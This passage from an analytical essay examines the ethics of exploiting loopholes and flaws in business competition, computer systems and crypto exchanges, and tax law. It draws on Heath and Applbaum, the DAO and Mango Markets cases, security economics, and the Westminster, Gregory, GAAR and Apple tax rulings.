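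Applbaum does leave open one justification, based on fair play. Philosophers usually use fair play to argue that someone who willingly benefits from a cooperative scheme is obliged to carry a fair share of its burdens. Applbaum uses it to argue for a permission. For instance, a negotiator who has gained for years by hiding her own limit has little ground to complain when the other side hides its limit from her. The conditions are strict, and Applbaum thinks adversary professions typically fail to give the people they harm reasons those people could reasonably accept. The fish farmer gains nothing from the dye works' contest with its rival, so fair play doesn't permit the manager to harm him.

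### Heath's licence to compete

Heath agrees with Applbaum that morality still applies within a competition, but he is more interested in the exemptions competition creates. He thinks society has reason to release competitors from some everyday duties because healthy competition benefits outsiders, such as the buyers in a price war. Since the exemptions exist for the sake of those outsiders, they cover only conduct that benefits them.

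Competitors need not care about those benefits, as long as their methods are consistent with the purpose of the contest. As an example of a method that isn't, Heath cites the figure skater Tonya Harding, who in 1994 sent a member of her entourage to injure her main rival, Nancy Kerrigan. Practising and injuring a rival are both ways of trying to win, but spectators gain only from the practice. Rauterberg (2016) summarises the business version as a duty to maximise shareholders' wealth if and only if doing so makes society as a whole more efficient.

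Heath limits the licence to market transactions. Relations inside a firm depend on cooperation, and managers often have great power over their subordinates, so stricter duties apply there. In the dye case, even if competition could excuse the discharge, it would not excuse the manager for sending a newly hired operator to open the valve without saying what was in the tank.

The rule against gaming is needed because rule-makers cannot always ban the conduct they want to prevent. Athletes with asthma need drugs that open the airways, and athletes without it can take the same drugs to improve their performance. Officials cannot reliably tell the two groups apart, so they do not ban the drugs. A healthy athlete who takes them is within the rules but is doing what the ban on performance-enhancing drugs is meant to prevent. Heath thinks regulated markets are full of such cases because law cannot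 draw fine enough distinctions. A firm should therefore follow the spirit of a regulation as well as its letter, and should obey it even when breaking it and paying the fine would be more profitable.

Heath states this rule without exceptions, though his reasoning seems to allow some. Suppose a law exists only to protect established taxi firms from new competitors, and a newcomer finds a gap in it and charges passengers less. The newcomer defeats the law's purpose, but passengers, who are outsiders to the competition, benefit. If competitive conduct is permitted because it benefits outsiders, the case against gaming a law is only as strong as the case for having that law.

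Heath's last rule for competitors is to "take the high road", which means that a rival's cheating does not justify cheating in return. He admits that competition makes this hard. If one surgeon performs unnecessary operations, other surgeons are under no extra pressure to do the same, but a firm whose rival cheats may lose its customers.

The Hungarian paprika makers who added paint because their rivals did were in that position. But their buyers swallowed lead, just as their rivals' buyers did. The licence depends on a public benefit, and the rivals' conduct did not restore it, so the makers who followed them had at most an excuse.

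### How market failures mark the limits

The paprika case also shows how Heath decides where the licence ends. Firms may compete on quality, and a better-looking spice would normally count as an improvement. But buyers judged the paprika by its colour and could not see the lead, so the makers who hid the most won customers. This information asymmetry is one kind of market failure, a condition under which competition stops producing its usual benefits. In Heath's view, a firm that profits from a market failure has gone beyond the licence, even if what it did was legal.

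A company can exploit hidden information without making a false statement. A food company may advertise a product as "now fat free" when it never contained any fat. The claim is true, and regulators would have trouble banning it. But it works only because some customers don't know the product was always fat free, and Heath considers it unethical.

Costs that fall on outsiders, which economists call negative externalities, are another market failure. Suppose that treating the waste would cost the dye works £100,000 a year, and that diluting it instead costs the fish farm £300,000. Even if the works passes the whole saving on to its customers, they gain £100,000 while the farm loses three times as much. The price of dye is too low because it leaves out the farm's loss, so people buy too much dye.

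Market power is the ability to set a price instead of accepting the going one. If the only seller of a part that costs £6 to make charges £10, a customer who would pay £8 goes without, although both sides would gain from a sale at £7. Economists call this lost gain a deadweight loss. A competitor would normally win that customer by charging less, so a firm that shuts competitors out prevents the price competition that justified letting it seek profit.

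By 2014 Heath had turned these ideas into a list of ten duties, which Blunden (2021) reproduces in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*. They include competing only through price and quality, and not opposing regulation that corrects market failures. Heath's 2023 book gives a simpler account. As Mejia and Mass describe it, a firm may decide how much to produce, what to charge and how to make production more efficient. It must avoid anti-competitive practices, limit the harm it does to outsiders, refrain from exploiting customers' ignorance and not make it more expensive for people to reach and carry out agreements.

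### Whether the account gives usable guidance

Heath's critics have attacked the economics behind these duties. The theory that competitive markets are efficient assumes perfect competition and no market failures, conditions no real economy meets. Economists have also proved, in the general theory of the second best, that when one of these conditions fails, meeting more of the others may not make the economy more efficient. For example, a monopolist that pollutes a river sells less, and therefore pollutes less, than competing firms would, so breaking it up could leave people worse off. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, concludes that Heath's approach yields no substantive ethical guidance.

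The objection is awkward for Heath because he used the same theorem in 2007 against writers who thought markets made morality unnecessary. Blunden replies that the duties rest on a generalisation from experience that exploiting a market failure in a reasonably competitive market usually prevents exchanges that would have benefited both sides. Where competition plainly works badly, as with roads and sewers, governments tend to maintain monopolies anyway. This reply is adequate for cases like lead in paprika, where the wrong is obvious without a theorem, but it is less convincing where the effects of a strategy are hard to trace.

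Managers would often find them hard to trace. Mejia and Mass observe that few managers have the training in economics and philosophy to identify a market failure, and that most sellers have some power over their prices. Heath tells those sellers to exercise restraint, but it is unclear how much. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, finds that this vagueness leaves managers wide discretion and thinks they should seek democratic guidance in using it. Heath's partial answer is that managers usually know best whether a strategy lowers their costs or shifts them to someone else, as the manager of the dye works certainly did.

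Mejia and Mass also object to how Heath treats lying. In 2007 he listed deception among the sharp practices that competition does not license. By their account, he permits dishonesty in a sale in the 2023 book unless it damages trust so badly that buyers and sellers stop dealing with each other. They object that no customer forgives a lie because the market as a whole survived it. Applbaum's used-car buyer would agree, since her complaint is that the dealer wronged her, whatever the effect on the used-car market. Heath's account explains why competitors may harm each other better than it explains what they owe to a particular person they have harmed.

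### Whether Heath asks too little on justice

An efficient market can leave some people very poor. Heath gives the state the job of correcting this through tax and redistribution, and lets firms concentrate on efficiency. Abraham Singer, whose argument Blunden sets out, replies that this division of labour is fair only if the state does its part, which states routinely fail to do. Singer calls these failures "justice failures" and argues that managers have duties to help correct them, partly because corporations have so much influence over hiring, investment and politics.

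Blunden defends the division of labour on practical grounds. When firms set prices with equality in mind, prices stop reflecting what things cost, and some exchanges that would benefit both sides never happen. Governments can usually achieve the same equality with less waste through taxes. Blunden would still add any duty of justice that doesn't reduce efficiency, such as not using corporate money to distort democratic politics. Other duties involve a trade-off, and Blunden accepts that whether to add them depends on how much efficiency a person would give up for more equality.

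Blunden's argument is sound advice about who should be given a task, but it does little for people whose government has not taken the task on. However, under the duties Singer proposes, unelected managers would have to decide what equality requires, which is what Friedman objected to. The dispute matters less for exploits than it might seem, because Heath and Singer agree that firms should not profit from market failures.

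### Whether he asks too much of a firm with ruthless rivals

Heath conceded in 2007 that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from following all his rules in the near term. Blunden reports Heath's later view that a company that stops exploiting market failures while its rivals continue will soon go out of business. A critic can fairly ask what use a duty is if it bankrupts the conscientious firm and leaves the market to the others.

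Heath answers, and Singer agrees, that the threat of ruin is only an excuse, which a firm can use only if it is trying to bring its rivals into line, for instance by supporting regulation that would bind them all. So besides closing down or carrying on as before, the manager of the dye works can ask the river authority to cap the volume of waste.

The condition is also a fair test of his sincerity. Both plants do better if both hold back, so a manager who dilutes his waste only because his rival does should welcome a cap on both. If he opposes the cap, he has another reason for diluting his waste.

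Neither philosopher's position, as Blunden reports it, specifies how much effort the condition requires, though one letter to the authority would be too little. The fish farmer also keeps losing fish until the authority acts, however sincerely the manager campaigns.

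## Computer security: the attacker, the designer and the flaw

The manager of the dye works could have broken his permit because it could not physically stop him from opening a valve, whereas a computer program blocks whatever its code does not allow. An intruder who gets in through a flaw can therefore argue, like a gamer who exploits a glitch, that the system allowed it. This makes premise 1, that the move was within the rules, look stronger than it did in sport or business.

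But "allows" can mean either "makes possible" or "gives permission." A door with a broken lock allows a stranger in only in the first sense, since the owner hasn't agreed to the visit. Likewise, code determines what a machine will do, but that doesn't mean anyone entitled to decide has agreed to it.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself onto thousands of computers and brought many of them to a halt. It spread partly through flaws in two ordinary programs, one for sending mail and one for looking up other users. Morris argued that he was entitled to use computers at several universities and had at most exceeded that permission. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court took an interpretivist view of software and upheld his conviction because he had not used either program "in any way related to their intended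 function".

In 2021 the Supreme Court read the same statute more literally. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a database he was supposed to use only for police work. The court held that he had not broken the statute, because his login gave him access to the database and his reason for looking did not matter. But his employer had given him that login, whereas nobody had offered Morris the flaws he used. Neither court treated everything a machine will do as permitted by its owner.

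### Schneier's account of hacking

In *A Hacker's Mind*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2023) treats hacking as something people can do to any system of rules. He defines a hack as "something that the system permits but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers", which also describes an exploit. The tax code's vulnerabilities are called loopholes, and its hackers are accountants and tax attorneys. The filibuster is a political hack that, according to Schneier in *The Big Idea*, the Roman senator Cato the Younger invented in 60 BCE. It is now an ordinary part of business in the United States Senate.

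The definition leaves open which system has to permit the move. Schneier counts insider trading as a hack of financial exchanges. An exchange's computers will accept an insider's order, although American securities law has long punished such trades. He explains that more general systems, such as a sport's governing body or the courts, decide whether a hack may stand. An intruder who says "the system allowed it" therefore has to say which system, because the code is usually only one of several that apply.

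Schneier also argues that these decisions favour the rich, who can pay experts to find hacks, make more use of them and influence the people who decide whether to ban them. He mentions Uber and Airbnb, which built their businesses on getting around local regulations. In 2013 California created a new class of licence for ride-hailing. But when ordinary travellers took "mileage runs", cheap flights taken only to collect frequent-flyer points, the airlines changed their schemes to make them less rewarding.

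These examples illustrate the claim but do not test it. Rule-makers sometimes keep a hack because it is an improvement. Ice hockey kept curved sticks, which Schneier says made play more exciting, and many passengers liked Uber. A proper test would compare similar hacks by rich and poor players, but Schneier did not choose his anecdotes that way.

He wants societies to patch their laws as readily as software companies patch phones. *How to Know if You're a Hacker, and Other Life Hacks*, a review of the book, calls his remedies "too vague to be of real comfort". A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a tax reform needs a majority in a legislature, and those who profit from the loophole can lobby against it.

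### The DAO and the split in Ethereum

The slogan "code is law" comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who used it in 1999 to warn that software was regulating people's behaviour much as law does. Some cryptocurrency users later turned it into the principle that whatever the code permits is permissible. The first major test of that principle came on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain in identical copies. It can also run programs, and its currency is called ether.

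The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund in the form of such a program. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, from people who would vote on how to invest it. Under its published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

Members could withdraw their share, but the program sent the money before recording the withdrawal. A member who asked again before it was recorded got paid again. On 17 June 2016 someone used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. The next day someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter, though nobody verified the writer's identity. The writer said they had studied the code, found a "feature" that rewarded withdrawals with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". They cited The DAO's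 terms and threatened to sue anyone who took the money back.

The program held the ether in a separate fund for several weeks before anyone could spend it, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. On 20 July most of them adopted a new version of the software that moved the ether to an account from which The DAO's members could reclaim it. A minority thought a ledger was worthless if a majority could rewrite it, so they kept running the old version. That version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

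No court ruled on the letter's argument. The reversal showed only that most users would not accept the result, whether or not the attacker had broken a rule. But anyone who believes that code is law, and that everything the system permits is therefore legitimate, has little ground to complain about the reversal, because Ethereum's design lets users run whatever software they choose.

The episode partly supports Schneier's claim about power. The DAO held roughly a seventh of all ether, so many influential people stood to lose. But influence was not always enough. In November 2017 a flaw in software from Parity, a company led by one of Ethereum's founders, froze more than 500,000 ether, and the following April ether holders voted against a rescue.

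### What the courts decided about Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg tested the principle in front of a jury. Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange run by a program that lent to users against the value of their holdings. In October 2022 Eisenberg opened two accounts there and traded with himself, so that one account held a huge bet on the price of MNGO, the exchange's own token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges until its price had risen more than tenfold. The program valued his bet at the new price and let him borrow about $110 million of other people's deposits against it, according to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Avraham Eisenberg* (2023). The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving depositors with collateral worth far less than the loan.

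Eisenberg announced on Twitter that he and his team had taken "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed", even if its developers had not foreseen the consequences. He returned $67 million in a settlement with the exchange's token holders, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. At his trial in April 2024, his lawyers argued that Mango Markets had allowed the trades. Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes the prosecutors' reply that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal". The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud.

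In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions, for two different reasons. *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025) explains that he vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them. That ruling left prosecutors free to consider charging the defendant again, and it did not decide whether manipulating the price was lawful.

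Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a false statement and he found no evidence of one. Mango Markets had no terms of service and did not require users to promise repayment. It had "just the word 'borrow'", which Subramanian thought could as easily have been "access collateral". The program also measured the current value of Eisenberg's collateral itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated it.

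The ruling supports a narrower conclusion than the one in DL News' *‘Code is law’ just won in court in victory for DeFi*. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge considered what Mango Markets allowed only when assessing conduct on Mango Markets. He judged Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, where Mango's code did not apply.

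Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In their December 2025 brief, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay and that fraud doesn't require a written contract. They add that, under Mango's user guide, borrowers were to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. The guide is their best evidence, since the judge had relied on the absence of any such condition. They also compare the program to the software banks use to approve loans, and note that people could pause or change it, as happened after Eisenberg's trades.

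The case was hard for prosecutors because a borrower on such an exchange can usually walk away and forfeit the collateral. Eisenberg differed from an ordinary borrower because he had inflated the price of his collateral. That is better described as market manipulation than as a broken promise, and the manipulation charge failed only because prosecutors brought it in the wrong place.

### The brothers who tricked the trading bots

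The issue arose again in the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who operated an Ethereum validator, a computer that helps decide which transactions enter the ledger and in what order. In April 2023 they used a flaw in the surrounding software to trick automated trading programs that make money by placing trades around other people's. The brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds. Their first trial ended without a verdict in November 2025, after the jury said in a note that it was making no progress (Inner City Press, 2026).

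On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), she found no false statement that could support a fraud conviction and described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She wrote that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of the software's design, but that this did not make it fraud. She expressly declined to say whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral", or whether it violated laws they had not been charged under.

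Critics of the prosecution had worried that the government would invent a code of conduct for validators and punish people for breaking it. That is a good reason for a criminal court to require a clear rule made in advance. It is a weaker reason not to blame someone, because blame doesn't carry a prison sentence. The owners of the trading programs also made money by exploiting other people's transactions, so they look more like poker players than like the fish farmer. Mango's depositors had a stronger complaint, since many of them had only left money on an exchange.

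### Why those who could fix a flaw often don't

All three schemes depended on flaws that somebody could have removed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't suffer the losses when they fail.

His clearest evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund it or prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they used the money more effectively.

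The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose the maker of a home router could remove a flaw for £1 a unit, and leaving it in would cost each owner £5 on average. Fixing it would save £4 a unit overall. But buyers can't see the flaw, so a maker who charges £1 more for a safer router loses sales to one who doesn't. Some of the damage also falls on strangers. Anderson remarked that people who would pay $100 to protect their own computers would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals using them to attack somebody else. Where the first company into a market tends to win it, it is rational to sell early and fix flaws later.

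Anderson also showed why even a diligent maker will miss flaws. In an example with figures like his, a product has a million flaws, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours can expect to find one (1,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). A maker who spends 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the maker has missed the attacker's flaw.

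Premise 4, that the rule-makers could have foreseen and prevented the harm, is therefore often false when applied to a particular flaw. But they can foresee that there will be flaws and prepare to repair them. The DAO's designers had less excuse than most. Programmers had publicly described this type of flaw days before the theft, and on 12 June Stephan Tual, of the company that wrote the code, announced that no DAO funds were at risk.

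### Moving the cost to software makers

The European Union has adopted two laws that shift part of this cost. One, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must ensure that the products they sell have no known exploitable flaws, and must provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Breaching these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their products.

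The revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay compensation for damage caused by defects, whether or not they were at fault. A missing security update can be such a defect. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses, so Mango's depositors could not have claimed under it.

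The United States has moved the other way. The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy of March 2023 proposed making companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions with their software, but Congress has not passed such a law. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a plan to make federal suppliers submit proof of secure development. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for suppliers to vouch for their security practices, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for. Most American software companies can still disclaim liability in their licence terms.

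### Why a careless maker does not clear the attacker

Suppose a company sells an internet-connected heating controller, learns of a flaw in it and ignores the flaw for a year. An attacker uses the flaw to switch off a family's boiler in January, the pipes burst and repairs cost €20,000. Under the directive, the company owes the family the full €20,000, even though the attacker contributed to the damage. The attacker has still committed a crime, and national law determines whether the company can recover any of the money from them.

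The family can collect the €20,000 only once, but blame does not have to be divided the way compensation is. The company neglected a danger it knew about, the attacker deliberately froze a house, and neither party's fault reduces the other's. The directive lets courts reduce the payment if the family were also at fault, for instance by not installing an update that would have fixed the flaw, but that would not give the attacker any more right to switch off the boiler.

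A designer's conduct can help an attacker's defence in one way, by showing that the designer had agreed to the move. Some companies invite outsiders to break into their systems and pay them for the flaws they find. If an exchange tells its users in writing that any trade the program accepts is fair, it has given them a kind of permission. Negligence does not show agreement, just as leaving a door unlocked does not invite anyone in. Both American judges relied on the absence of terms of use, but the absence of a prohibition is weaker evidence of agreement than an invitation.

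### Reporting a flaw instead of using it

Security researchers have developed a practice called coordinated disclosure, which gives a person who finds a flaw an alternative to exploiting it or saying nothing and leaving it for somebody else. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, which confirms it and prepares a repair. They then publish the flaw on an agreed date so that users know to install the update.

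Makers used to ignore many such reports, or threaten the people who sent them, so finders commonly set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker repairs the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If not, it publishes them when the deadline passes. The deadline puts users at some risk, since attackers can read the details too, but it also gives the maker a reason to act, which it might otherwise lack if Anderson is right.

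Governments now support the practice. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a policy for receiving reports of security flaws.

This weakens the rules-of-the-game defence, since an exploiter can no longer say that the only alternative was to leave the flaw in place. The Peraire-Bueno brothers knew they could report a flaw. Toon notes that soon after their $25 million trade they reported a different one, under the name "Low Carb Crusader". Eisenberg's settlement let him keep more than $40 million, which people at the time called a "bug bounty", the usual term for a reward for reporting a flaw. But someone who reports a flaw leaves the owner free to decide what to pay, while Eisenberg was already holding the depositors' money when he negotiated.

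Disclosure works less well when nobody can repair the program. The DAO's code could not be changed once it was running, and after the theft everyone knew about the flaw while most of the fund was still inside. A group of volunteers used the same flaw to take out most of the remaining ether before another thief could. The code allowed this as much as it had allowed the theft, but the volunteers took the ether to return it to The DAO's members.

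## Law: how courts and legislatures treat those who use loopholes

Unlike the DAO's program, which paid out whatever its code produced, a statute has no effect until officials and judges interpret it. A court can therefore ask whether the legislature meant to allow what someone has done. Lawyers have argued about this most in taxation, where two transactions with the same practical result can lead to very different tax bills.

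### Two tax cases from 1935

The Duke of Westminster paid surtax, an extra income tax on the rich. He could deduct annual payments he was bound by deed to make, but not his servants' wages. In 1930 he signed a deed promising his gardener, Frank Allman, 38 shillings a week for seven years, whether or not Allman kept working. The Duke's solicitors wrote to Allman that he could still claim full wages on top, but that they expected him to accept his usual total. If that total was 60 shillings, the figure one judge used, Allman now got 38 under the deed and 22 in wages. His total pay was unchanged, and the Duke could deduct £98 16s a year. The Duke made similar arrangements with about a hundred employees.

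In *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935), the House of Lords allowed the deduction by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax. Lord Russell rejected taxing people according to the spirit of a statute when its words did not cover them. Lord Atkin dissented, but only because he read the solicitors' letter as a contract under which Allman took the 38 shillings as part of his wages. He too accepted that the Duke had a legal right to arrange his affairs to minimise his tax.

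Four months earlier, the US Supreme Court had ruled against a taxpayer who also relied on the wording of a statute. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 valuable shares in another company, Monitor. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. But the law did not tax shares that an owner received in a corporate "reorganization", which it defined as a transfer of assets between companies under the same control. On 18 September 1928 Gregory set up a new company. Three days later her old company transferred the Monitor shares to it, and on 24 September she dissolved it and took the shares. She sold them for $133,333 and reported a capital gain of $76,008, on which the tax was much lower.

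In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Gregory's transaction met every element of the tax law's definition of a reorganization. The Supreme Court agreed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but it asked whether her transaction was "the thing which the statute intended". It decided that Congress had meant to help businesses reorganize, and that no business had been reorganized by using a company that existed for six days and did no business. Gregory had to pay tax as if she had received a dividend.

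The British judges left the Treasury, and so other taxpayers, to bear the cost of the loophole until Parliament closed it, while the American judges made the person who had used it pay. The facts explain part of the difference. The Duke had taken on a real obligation because, as Lord Macmillan pointed out, his servants could have left and gone on collecting their weekly payments. Gregory's new company had no purpose apart from saving tax. British courts later moved towards the American approach, especially after 1981, when the House of Lords refused to let a farming company, W.T. Ramsay, deduct a loss it had bought as part of a ready-made scheme.

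### The British general anti-abuse rule

In 2013 Parliament went further and passed a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR). Under the *Finance Act 2013*, a court first asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. Much ordinary tax planning meets that condition, but an arrangement is abusive only if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". To decide this, the court considers whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions, whether any steps were contrived and whether the aim was to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

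The rule repeats "reasonable" deliberately, and lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The British tax authority's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (HMRC, 2020), which courts must take into account, explains that a judge asks whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable, rather than whether it was. A judge who disapproves of a scheme must therefore let it stand under this rule if the opposite view is also reasonable.

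But the guidance excludes some views, including the view that officials and drafters must get the law right and that, if they fail, there is nothing wrong with exploiting their mistakes. HMRC accepts that many people, including eminent lawyers, may believe this, but says it cannot count as reasonable here because the rule exists to deter people from exploiting such mistakes. In effect, Parliament has ruled out the rules-of-the-game defence for abusive tax schemes.

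To see how the test works, suppose Parliament encourages investment in films by letting anyone who sells shares in a film company at a loss deduct the loss from their income. A dentist who pays tax at 40% buys all the shares in a new film company for £200,000. The company makes no films. It pays £190,000 into a trust for his children, and he then sells the shares for £10,000. His family still has the £200,000, but he claims a loss of £190,000, which would save him £76,000 in tax (40% of £190,000). After paying the scheme's promoter £20,000, he would be £56,000 ahead.

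No provision in the statute covers companies that give their money to the investor's children, so the dentist has complied with its wording. But the scheme shows every sign of abuse. He would never have entered into it without the tax saving, nobody made a film, the trust was a contrived step, and he claimed a large loss without suffering one. Even if his barrister advised that the scheme worked, the court would still ask whether anyone could reasonably hold that view. If the answer is no, HMRC can refuse the deduction and collect the £76,000. It can also charge a penalty of 60% of that sum, or £45,600, which together with the promoter's fee would leave him £65,600 worse off than if he had done nothing.

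If the company had spent the money on a film that flopped, he could have kept the deduction, even if he chose films for the tax relief. The case is harder if the film is real but a distributor has promised to buy the shares for £150,000 whatever happens. Some advisers would call that prudent, while others would say that Parliament meant to reward people who risked the whole sum. If both views are reasonable, the rule doesn't apply, though HMRC can still challenge the arrangement under other tax laws.

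Neither side liked the wording. Graham Aaronson, the barrister who led the study behind the rule, had proposed protecting any arrangement that one could reasonably regard as a reasonable exercise of choices the tax Acts offered. Clifford Chance's *The draft GAAR* (2012) warned that the government's version might be more intrusive than his. Campaigners thought the rule was far too weak. Tax Research UK's *The general anti-abuse rule is a step in the right direction* (2013) complained that it would not affect Google or Amazon. HMRC's guidance confirms that the rule did not cover many of the multinational arrangements then in the news, because they relied on established international rules for dividing profits between countries.

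### The parliamentary hearing of 2012

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee had questioned executives from Amazon, Google and Starbucks about those arrangements on 12 November 2012. Google billed most of its sales outside the United States through Ireland. The Register (2012) put its British sales in 2011 at £2.5 billion, but Tax Journal's *‘We pay the right amount of tax’, Google boss told Channel 4 News* reports that its British company recorded revenue of only £396 million and paid £6 million in corporation tax. Amazon ran its British business through Luxembourg. Starbucks had reported a profit in Britain in only one of the previous 15 years. Tax Journal's *Hodge* describes how Starbucks' British company paid royalties to a regional headquarters in Amsterdam and got its coffee beans through Switzerland at a 20% mark-up.

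Matt Brittin of Google told the committee that the company paid all the tax it legally owed. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, replied, "We're not accusing you of being illegal, we're accusing you of being immoral." Brittin also told Channel 4 News that Google paid what it should under "systems that are set up by politicians". The following May, Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that Britain should change its laws if it wanted more tax (Lo Dico, 2013, *Google tax policy is 'just capitalism'*). When a barrister asked him whether Google would follow the spirit of the tax laws, Schmidt answered, "You'll have to define the difference", according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

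The companies' reply is stronger than the same reply would be from the dye works. Killing fish does harm even if a permit allows it, but nobody owes a particular amount of corporation tax until a law sets it. A company that decided for itself what it ought to pay would also have no obvious figure to aim for. That December, Starbucks tried to calm its customers by promising to pay about £20 million over two years whether or not it made a profit, which made the tax look more like a donation. Hodge and her colleagues also sat in the legislature that could have changed the law.

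But in Google's case, critics could answer Schmidt's challenge without relying on their own idea of a fair tax bill, because they could judge the company by a principle it had endorsed. Google accepted in front of the committee that countries should tax profits where the economic activity behind them takes place. It said this was mainly California, where its engineers worked. The committee pointed out that the profits went to Bermuda, so Google's arrangements defeated the principle.

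Governments also deserved some of the blame. Lin Homer, the head of HMRC, told the committee, "All HMRC can do is to apply the laws". Tax Journal's *Google, Amazon and Starbucks to face Public Accounts Committee* also quotes Pascal Saint-Amans, the senior tax official at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as admitting that governments may have encouraged aggressive tax planning. Parliament could not solve the problem alone because Britain had tax treaties with more than 100 countries.

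In 2015, Parliament eventually introduced a tax on profits diverted from Britain, and a top-up tax on multinationals that pay too little tax abroad took effect at the end of 2023. In UK Parliament's *Oral evidence*, Brittin told the same committee that Google had agreed in 2016 to pay £130 million to settle an HMRC inquiry that had started six years earlier. The settlement suggests that the amount the law required was less clear than Brittin had implied in 2012, though it doesn't prove that Google had broken the law.

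### Apple and Ireland

Apple had a better excuse than Google, because Irish tax officials had approved its arrangements in writing in 1991 and 2007. The rulings covered how two Apple subsidiaries calculated their Irish profits. Both subsidiaries were incorporated in Ireland but not tax resident there, and they allocated most of their profits to "head offices" that had no staff or premises and were not taxable anywhere. The European Commission calculated that one of them, Apple Sales International, paid an effective tax rate of 0.005% in 2014, or €50 on every million euros of profit.

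EU law restricts state aid, which includes advantages that a government gives to particular firms and that distort competition. In 2016 the European Commission ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal aid and must recover up to €13 billion plus interest. Ireland appealed alongside Apple, arguing that it had applied its own tax law correctly, and in 2020 the EU's General Court found that the Commission had not proved its case. On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment and confirmed the order to pay. The court accepted that the Irish branches should have been taxed on the profits from Apple's intellectual property, because the empty head offices could not have been managing it.

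The order that Apple pay Ireland about €14 billion was meant to remove an unfair advantage rather than to punish. Apple's rivals had been competing against a company that paid almost no tax on the profits at issue, and a fine on Ireland would have left Apple with the benefit. Apple therefore had to repay the aid to Ireland, even though Ireland had broken EU law by granting it and Apple had relied on Irish officials. Similarly, a person who receives money from a trustee who had no right to give it away may have to return it without having done anything wrong. The judgment shows that official permission may not entitle a player to keep the gains, but it doesn't settle whether Apple deserved blame.

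### Whether people can know in advance what is forbidden

Apple's case also raises the main objection to looking beyond the letter of a rule. Under the rule of law, people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and officials should not be able to invent requirements afterwards. Lord Tomlin made this point in 1935 by quoting an old contrast between the straight measuring rod of the law and the "crooked cord of discretion". More recently, Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* argued that businesses fear having to guess what Parliament would have done about a case it never considered.

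The British rule includes several safeguards for this reason. HMRC must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule, and has to prove that the arrangement was abusive. If HMRC had publicly accepted a common practice, this counts in favour of a taxpayer who followed it. HMRC also publishes worked examples, but these may decide disputes in which HMRC is a party. The rule gives taxpayers no way to get a particular plan cleared in advance.

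A more basic answer is that people who exploit loopholes are seldom taken by surprise. The dentist knew that he was claiming a loss he had not suffered, and he paid £20,000 to take a legal risk in the hope of a gain. If he loses, he doesn't risk prison, as a criminal defendant might. The tax court refuses the deduction, which leaves him roughly where he would have been without the scheme. This answer is less convincing when there is also a 60% penalty.

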